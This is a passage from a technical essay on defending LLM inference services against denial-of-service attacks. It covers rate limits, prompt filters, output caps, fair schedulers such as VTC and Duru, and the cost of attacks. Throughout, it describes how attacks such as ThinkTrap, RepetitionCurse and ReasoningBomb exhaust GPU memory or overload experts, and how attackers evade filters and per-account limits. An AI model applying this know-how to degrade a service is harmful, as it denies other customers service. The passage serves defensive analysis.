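| Price at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens | $0.0048 | $0.0123 |

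The long answer uses 8.7 times as many GB-seconds of memory but costs only 2.6 times as much, so its customer pays about 30% as much per GB-second. A slow server makes this worse, because if TPOT doubles, the long answer holds its memory for twice as long at the same price.

A new prompt can displace another customer's cached prefix, which is why PrefixShield charges tenants for cache blocks. A repetitive prompt can also keep GPUs waiting. An ordinary batch that occupies eight GPUs for one second uses 8 GPU-seconds. On Mixtral, a fully repetitive batch of the same size uses about 20 GPU-seconds.

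*Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared many short requests with a few long ones that had the same total number of tokens on an A100 GPU. Latency, throughput and GPU use differed widely. An operator can bill by the token but base limits on each customer's GB-seconds and GPU time.

### Identity and rate limits

The first control on a request is a limit tied to the customer's account. Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation for its Claude models lists separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each class of model. It says many other providers use one combined token limit. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, the limits apply to a whole organisation and rise with its usage tier. Anthropic may also reject requests when an organisation's usage rises sharply. This can slow a flood of requests, but it could also affect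 a customer whose product has just become popular.

Input read from the cache doesn't count towards Anthropic's default input limit. A customer allowed 2 million tokens per minute can therefore send 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. This makes sense for prefill, which the server mostly skips for cached tokens. But the GPU still reads those tokens at every decode step, so counting only uncached input understates the load on decode.

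Anthropic counts output tokens as the model generates them and ignores the maximum length that the customer requested. This is fair to customers who set a high maximum and get short answers. However, the number of tokens per minute says little about memory. For answers that arrive at a steady rate,

tokens in the cache = output tokens per second × TPOT × answer length ÷ 2

The table applies this to a customer who generates 40,960 output tokens per minute on the example GPU, again at 35 milliseconds per token and ignoring prompts.

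| Tokens per answer | Answers per minute | Cache needed, as a share of available memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 80 | 3% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 24% |
| 32,768 | 1.25 | 189% |

An output-token limit protects memory only when combined with a cap on the length of each answer. Limits on the number of requests are even weaker. Li and colleagues designed the ThinkTrap attack to stay within a limit of ten requests per minute, which they describe as typical of commercial services.

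Fixed limits also waste capacity. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, point out that a request limit holds back a busy customer even when the GPUs are idle.

Attackers can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts. Wang and colleagues recommend enforcing memory quotas on the person or company behind the accounts, for example by grouping accounts that share a payment method. This works only as well as the provider's identity checks, which are minimal on a free tier that requires only an email address.

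A single limit on all untrusted traffic doesn't depend on identity, but it can block legitimate requests that aren't authenticated. Gu and colleagues review Bounded Escalation, a defence for image-recognition systems that forward difficult inputs to the cloud. Under a flood from many identities, a global limit cut the P99 delay for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it raised the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests that the cloud rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%. LLM services should face the same trade-off, though the numbers will differ.

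### Filters on incoming prompts

A filter tries to recognise a hostile prompt before it reaches the GPU. Huang and colleagues considered one based on perplexity, which for this purpose is

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that a language model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 1.1 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 91%, and a perplexity of 4 means 25%. They measured three kinds of prompt with Llama-3-8B:

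| Prompt length in tokens | Natural text | Code | Repetitive prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 76.4 | 11.8 | 1.98 |
| 512 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 1.10 |
| 2,048 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 8,192 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 1.21 |

Huang and colleagues call such a filter impractical for two reasons. The first is that code can also have very low perplexity, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would reject legitimate programmers' prompts. But in their own table, code scored at least three times as high as repetitive prompts at every length, and a threshold of 2.5 would separate all the code from all the repetitive prompts.

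But the table gives only one value per length, so it doesn't show how much individual prompts vary. Legitimate prompts, such as a data file full of zeros or a long list of near-identical test cases, might well score below 2.5. On a service with a million prompts a day, a filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand would reject 1,000 legitimate prompts. An operator would have to test the filter on their own traffic to find out whether it is practical.

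Their other objection is that the filter needs a second model, which adds cost and delay. This is a fair criticism of this particular filter. If we ignore attention, running an 8-billion-parameter model over every prompt would add about 22% to the prefill arithmetic of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion, so the filter would need more than twice as much arithmetic as the model it protects.

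A simple repetition check avoids this overhead. The server can divide the number of distinct four-token sequences in a prompt by the total number of four-token sequences. This ratio is high for ordinary prose and near zero for a prompt that repeats one word thousands of times. A CPU can compute it in one pass, without a second model.

Li and colleagues' filter for repetitive answers used a similar four-token check, but it failed to stop ThinkTrap and lowered throughput from the start because it had to inspect every answer. That failure is weak evidence against checking prompts to prevent expert overload, because ThinkTrap needs only long answers, which can vary in wording, whereas RepetitionCurse relies on repetition. An attacker could still add some variety to get past the check, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much variety would spread the load across experts again.

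Perplexity filters can also flag unusually high values, which are common in text produced by automated search. Wang and colleagues note that this check catches some attacks but misses their own plain-text prompts. Detectors trained on known attacks can do very badly against new ones. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb, an attack that causes excessively long reasoning, evaded three kinds of detector 98.4% to 99.8% of the time.

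An operator could limit how many flagged prompts run at once instead of rejecting them. A legitimate customer whose prompt was flagged by mistake would then wait longer but still get an answer.

### Admission control

Once a request has passed the filters, the scheduler decides when to give it memory. With skip-ahead admission, a large request that doesn't fit no longer blocks small ones behind it. In the earlier example with 200 free blocks, all 20 small requests could start while the 300-block request waits. Wang and colleagues expect this to remove most of the head-of-line blocking that their attack causes.

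Skip-ahead admission hurts customers with long documents. If small requests keep taking each memory block as it comes free, a large request may never start, so the scheduler needs to limit how often others can overtake it. Skip-ahead admission also doesn't free the memory that running requests already hold, and that memory keeps slowing down decode for everyone.

A memory quota deals with that more directly. If each customer can hold at most 20% of the example GPU's cache, or about 41,000 tokens, no single customer can fill it, although five cooperating accounts still can. The quota also rules out a 60,000-token document, even when the GPU is otherwise empty. It must also allow for requests that grow, because one that starts with 500 tokens may hold 8,500 by the end.

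PD3F, another defence that Gu and colleagues review, estimates how demanding each request is, schedules it accordingly and ends excessive answers early. Its developers report up to 500% more access capacity under hostile load across six models.

### Output caps

A cap on answer length is the simplest protection against runaway answers, and the server can enforce it without deciding whether a request is hostile. Gu and colleagues distinguish enforced caps from softer methods, such as asking a model to reason concisely. That instruction cut answer length by about 48% in one study, but the model can ignore it and a hostile customer can remove it.

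The memory that capped answers use grows with the square of the cap, so halving the cap cuts it to a quarter. An operator can work backwards from the memory they are willing to lose:

cap = √(2 × cache tokens to give up ÷ (requests per second × TPOT))

To keep ten hostile requests per minute within 20% of the example GPU's cache, the cap can be at most about 3,800 tokens. At 100 requests per minute, the maximum falls to about 1,200. TPOT rises as memory fills, so a real cap should be lower.

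ThinkTrap reports less encouraging results for token caps. On the slow server that needed a cap of 128 tokens to stay stable, a cap of 1,024 made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that caps are hard to use as a defence, but their conclusion applies better to such a server than to a modern serving engine.

An output cap most affects customers with difficult problems. The median answer in Shi and colleagues' olympiad mathematics test was 17,089 tokens long, so a cap of 4,096 would have cut off more than half of the answers. Giving established customers a higher cap would help, but an attacker could try to qualify for one. An output cap also doesn't prevent attacks that overload experts during prefill, because they need only one output token. It also doesn't limit the total usage of an AI agent that makes hundreds of calls, each within the cap.

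### Fair scheduling

A fair scheduler limits a customer only when others are waiting. The best-known one for LLMs is the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which Sheng and colleagues built on continuous batching:

1. Each customer has a counter, which rises with every input token the server processes and every output token it generates. Output tokens count for more.
2. When there is room in the batch, the scheduler picks a request from the waiting customer with the lowest counter.
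3. When a customer returns after a break, VTC raises their counter to the lowest one among active customers, so nobody can save up credit while idle.

Suppose one customer sends 2,000-token requests and another sends 200-token requests with the same mix of input and output. Alternating between their requests would give the first customer ten times as much service. VTC instead runs about ten short requests for each long one.

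Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart two customers can get while both have requests waiting:

difference in service ≤ 2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M)

Here w_in and w_out are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the longest allowed prompt, and M is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. This limit doesn't grow with time, so shares even out in the long run, but it can still be large. The example GPU has room for 207,000 tokens, so one customer could get up to 414,000 output tokens ahead. Generating that many takes 15 minutes at 460 tokens per second, the speed of the 16-request batch in an earlier section.

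VTC has other weaknesses against an attacker. It never leaves the GPU idle while requests are waiting, so a hostile customer can fill an empty server before anyone else arrives. The original version doesn't evict running requests, so later customers have to wait for the attacker's long requests to finish. VTC also divides service by account. If ten ordinary customers all have requests waiting, an attacker with one account gets an eleventh of the service over time, but one with 90 accounts gets 90%.

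Li and colleagues tested a VTC-based method they call resource-aware scheduling on the eight Ascend processors that had collapsed under ThinkTrap. Each request could generate a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, before the server paused it, saved its state and moved it behind the others. This kept the service running against a single attacker sending ten prompts per minute, but it slowed legitimate requests with long answers because the server interrupted them too. Li and colleagues say that several attackers at once would congest the scheduler, but give no measurements for that case.

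This was the most successful defence in their comparison, but it isn't quite a test of VTC, which neither pauses requests nor gives them fixed turns. Li and colleagues also describe the defence inconsistently, writing first that the server pauses a request at the limit and later that it terminates the request. Termination would make the defence partly an output cap. Pausing shares out GPU time but frees memory only if the server moves the paused request's cache elsewhere.

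### Successors to VTC

Sheng and colleagues designed VTC so that operators can replace the token count with another measure of cost, and GB-seconds would be a natural choice for memory attacks. Later systems use other measures. Equinox, the scheduler by Wei and colleagues, combines a user score with a resource score based on throughput and GPU use. They report up to 1.3 times VTC's throughput and up to 60% lower TTFT on ordinary traffic. Each request adds this much to the user score:

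(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (waiting time + predicted running time))

Customers with low scores go first. Dividing by time is meant to compensate customers who get slow service, but it also favors customers whose requests take a long time to run. If times are in seconds and neither request has to wait, the long document in the opening example adds 10,000 ÷ 2.75 = 3,636 to its customer's score. The long answer adds 32,500 ÷ 29 = 1,121, although it uses 8.7 times as much memory. The resource score might offset some of this, but an operator worried about hostile traffic should check whether it does before adopting the formula. Equinox also relies on predicted answer lengths, which a customer may be able to manipulate.

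Duru, which Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, presented in November, needs no such predictions. It is for AI agents, whose tasks consist of many successive calls, and it measures how much each task has suffered from sharing:

slowdown = (running time when sharing + queueing time) ÷ running time alone

The server uses earlier measurements on the same hardware to estimate how long a task would take if it ran alone. In the tests, these estimates were off by at most 4.2%. The server then adjusts the slowdown for overall load. If four tasks share one worker, each is entitled to a quarter of it, so a task with a slowdown of 5 has a normalised slowdown of 1.25 and has received less than its fair share. Duru gives priority to the tasks that are furthest behind. Across several models and workloads, it cut the P99 normalised slowdown by 44% on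 average, while throughput stayed between 92% and 127% of the comparison system's.

This measure includes delays from memory, queueing and slow GPUs. But Duru divides capacity between tasks, not customers, so someone who starts 50 tasks is entitled to 50 shares, and an operator would need to add a per-customer limit. Lee and colleagues tested only ordinary agents.

### Making length predictions harder to exploit

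Schedulers such as TRAIL, which favour requests with short predicted answers, need protection against customers who manipulate the prediction. Dai and colleagues tested two simple rules. The first, a prediction floor, raises every prediction below a minimum to that minimum. The second, grouping, rounds predictions up to a multiple of a fixed interval, so the scheduler ignores small differences. The table shows results with up to 16 requests in a batch. The last two columns describe ordinary requests.

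| Rule | Attacker's speedup | 95th-percentile slowdown | Share that took longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (floor test) | 1.43 | 1.35 | 37% |
| Floor of 80 tokens | 1.36 | 1.26 | 27% |
| Floor of 120 tokens | 1.20 | 1.22 | 59% |
| None (grouping test) | 1.42 | 1.43 | 55% |
| Groups of 32 tokens | 1.42 | 1.38 | 51% |
| Groups of 64 tokens | 1.35 | 1.21 | 40% |
| Groups of 128 tokens | 1.25 | 1.13 | 44% |

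Groups of 128 tokens gave ordinary users the best protection from long delays. They may also have removed most of the advantage that a scheduler can remove. Shorter answers alone gave a speedup of 1.22 in the control runs described earlier, so little of the 1.25 speedup can come from jumping the queue.

These tests were small, with five sets of 25 requests. In the two rows without a rule, 37% and 55% of ordinary requests took longer, which shows how much chance matters. Coarse groups also reduce the benefit of predicting lengths. Answers had at most 512 tokens, so groups of 128 leave the scheduler only four priority levels.

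### Priority classes and separate pools

Providers already sell different levels of protection. Lee and colleagues list priority service from Azure, Google and AWS, reserved capacity from Azure and Google, and dedicated GPUs from Together AI and Nebius. Customers who use cheaper "flex" and batch services accept longer delays.

Priority protects higher-paying customers from an attack through a free or cheap tier, provided the server can evict low-priority requests when memory is full. Other customers on those lower tiers wait longer and may get no service during a long attack. An attacker can also buy priority, which makes the attack more expensive but more effective.

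Separate pools of GPUs offer stronger protection, because requests in one pool can't use another pool's memory or delay its experts. An operator could keep long requests in their own pool, so that runaway answers never take memory or computing time from short chats. Sorting requests by the maximum answer length the customer sets is safer than sorting by a predicted length, because the server can enforce the maximum and a customer gains nothing by understating it.

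However, legitimate customers with long requests then share a pool with the attackers. Splitting the hardware also makes ordinary service slower. In the M/M/1 model, replacing one server with two half-speed servers that each take half the traffic doubles the average time a request takes. Spare capacity avoids this, but the operator pays for it every day. In an earlier section, eight GPUs neutralised the memory attack until ordinary traffic grew.

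### What an attack costs each side

Li and colleagues put the cost of finding an attack prompt at about $0.02 for DeepSeek-R1, $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.44 for an OpenAI model. Using the prompt costs more. At the $2.15 per million output tokens they list for DeepSeek-R1, generating ten 4,096-token answers per minute costs about $5 an hour. They note that some providers offer open models free of charge, so price does not deter attackers there.

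In an expert-overload attack, the attacker pays the normal price per token, but the provider processes fewer tokens per hour. If every prompt is repetitive, prefill on eight GPUs runs at 82% of its normal throughput for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 40% for Mixtral. If hardware normally costs half of what customers pay, the provider still makes money on the Qwen model but loses money on Mixtral. The attack also delays answers to other customers, and no token price covers that harm.

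Prices could reflect memory use better. In the opening example, the cache is 17 times as large when the model writes the last token of the long answer as when it writes the first, yet both tokens cost the same. Charging more per token as a conversation grows would make memory attacks more expensive, but it would also make bills harder to predict and penalise honest customers with long tasks. Some pricing already accounts for storage time. In August 2025, Anthropic counted each token written to the cache as 1.25 tokens of a customer's reserved capacity if it was kept for five minutes and as 2 if it was kept for an hour, so storing a token for twelve times as long used only 1.6 times as much of the allowance.

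Autoscaling, which rents more GPUs when the service slows down, can prevent an outage, but the operator may have to pay for the extra GPUs. Suppose ordinary traffic needs 100 GPUs, prefill takes up all their time, and an attacker sends an equal number of tokens in repetitive prompts. For Mixtral, a batch in which half the tokens are the attacker's takes 1.61 times as long as an ordinary one, so the service needs 2 × 100 × 1.61 = 322 GPUs. At normal prices, ordinary customers pay for 100 of these and the attacker pays for another 100. The operator must cover the remaining 122, which cost $366 an hour at $3 per GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the slowdown is 1.12, so the operator covers 24 GPUs at $72 an hour.

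New GPUs also take time to load the model, so a short attack can be over before they help. An operator can set a maximum number of GPUs, but an attack that needs more than that causes delays again. The trigger for scaling also matters. Duru, for example, adds GPUs when its tasks slow down too much, and an attacker's tasks would count too. If the operator counts only delays to established customers, hostile requests that slow down nobody else won't add to the bill.
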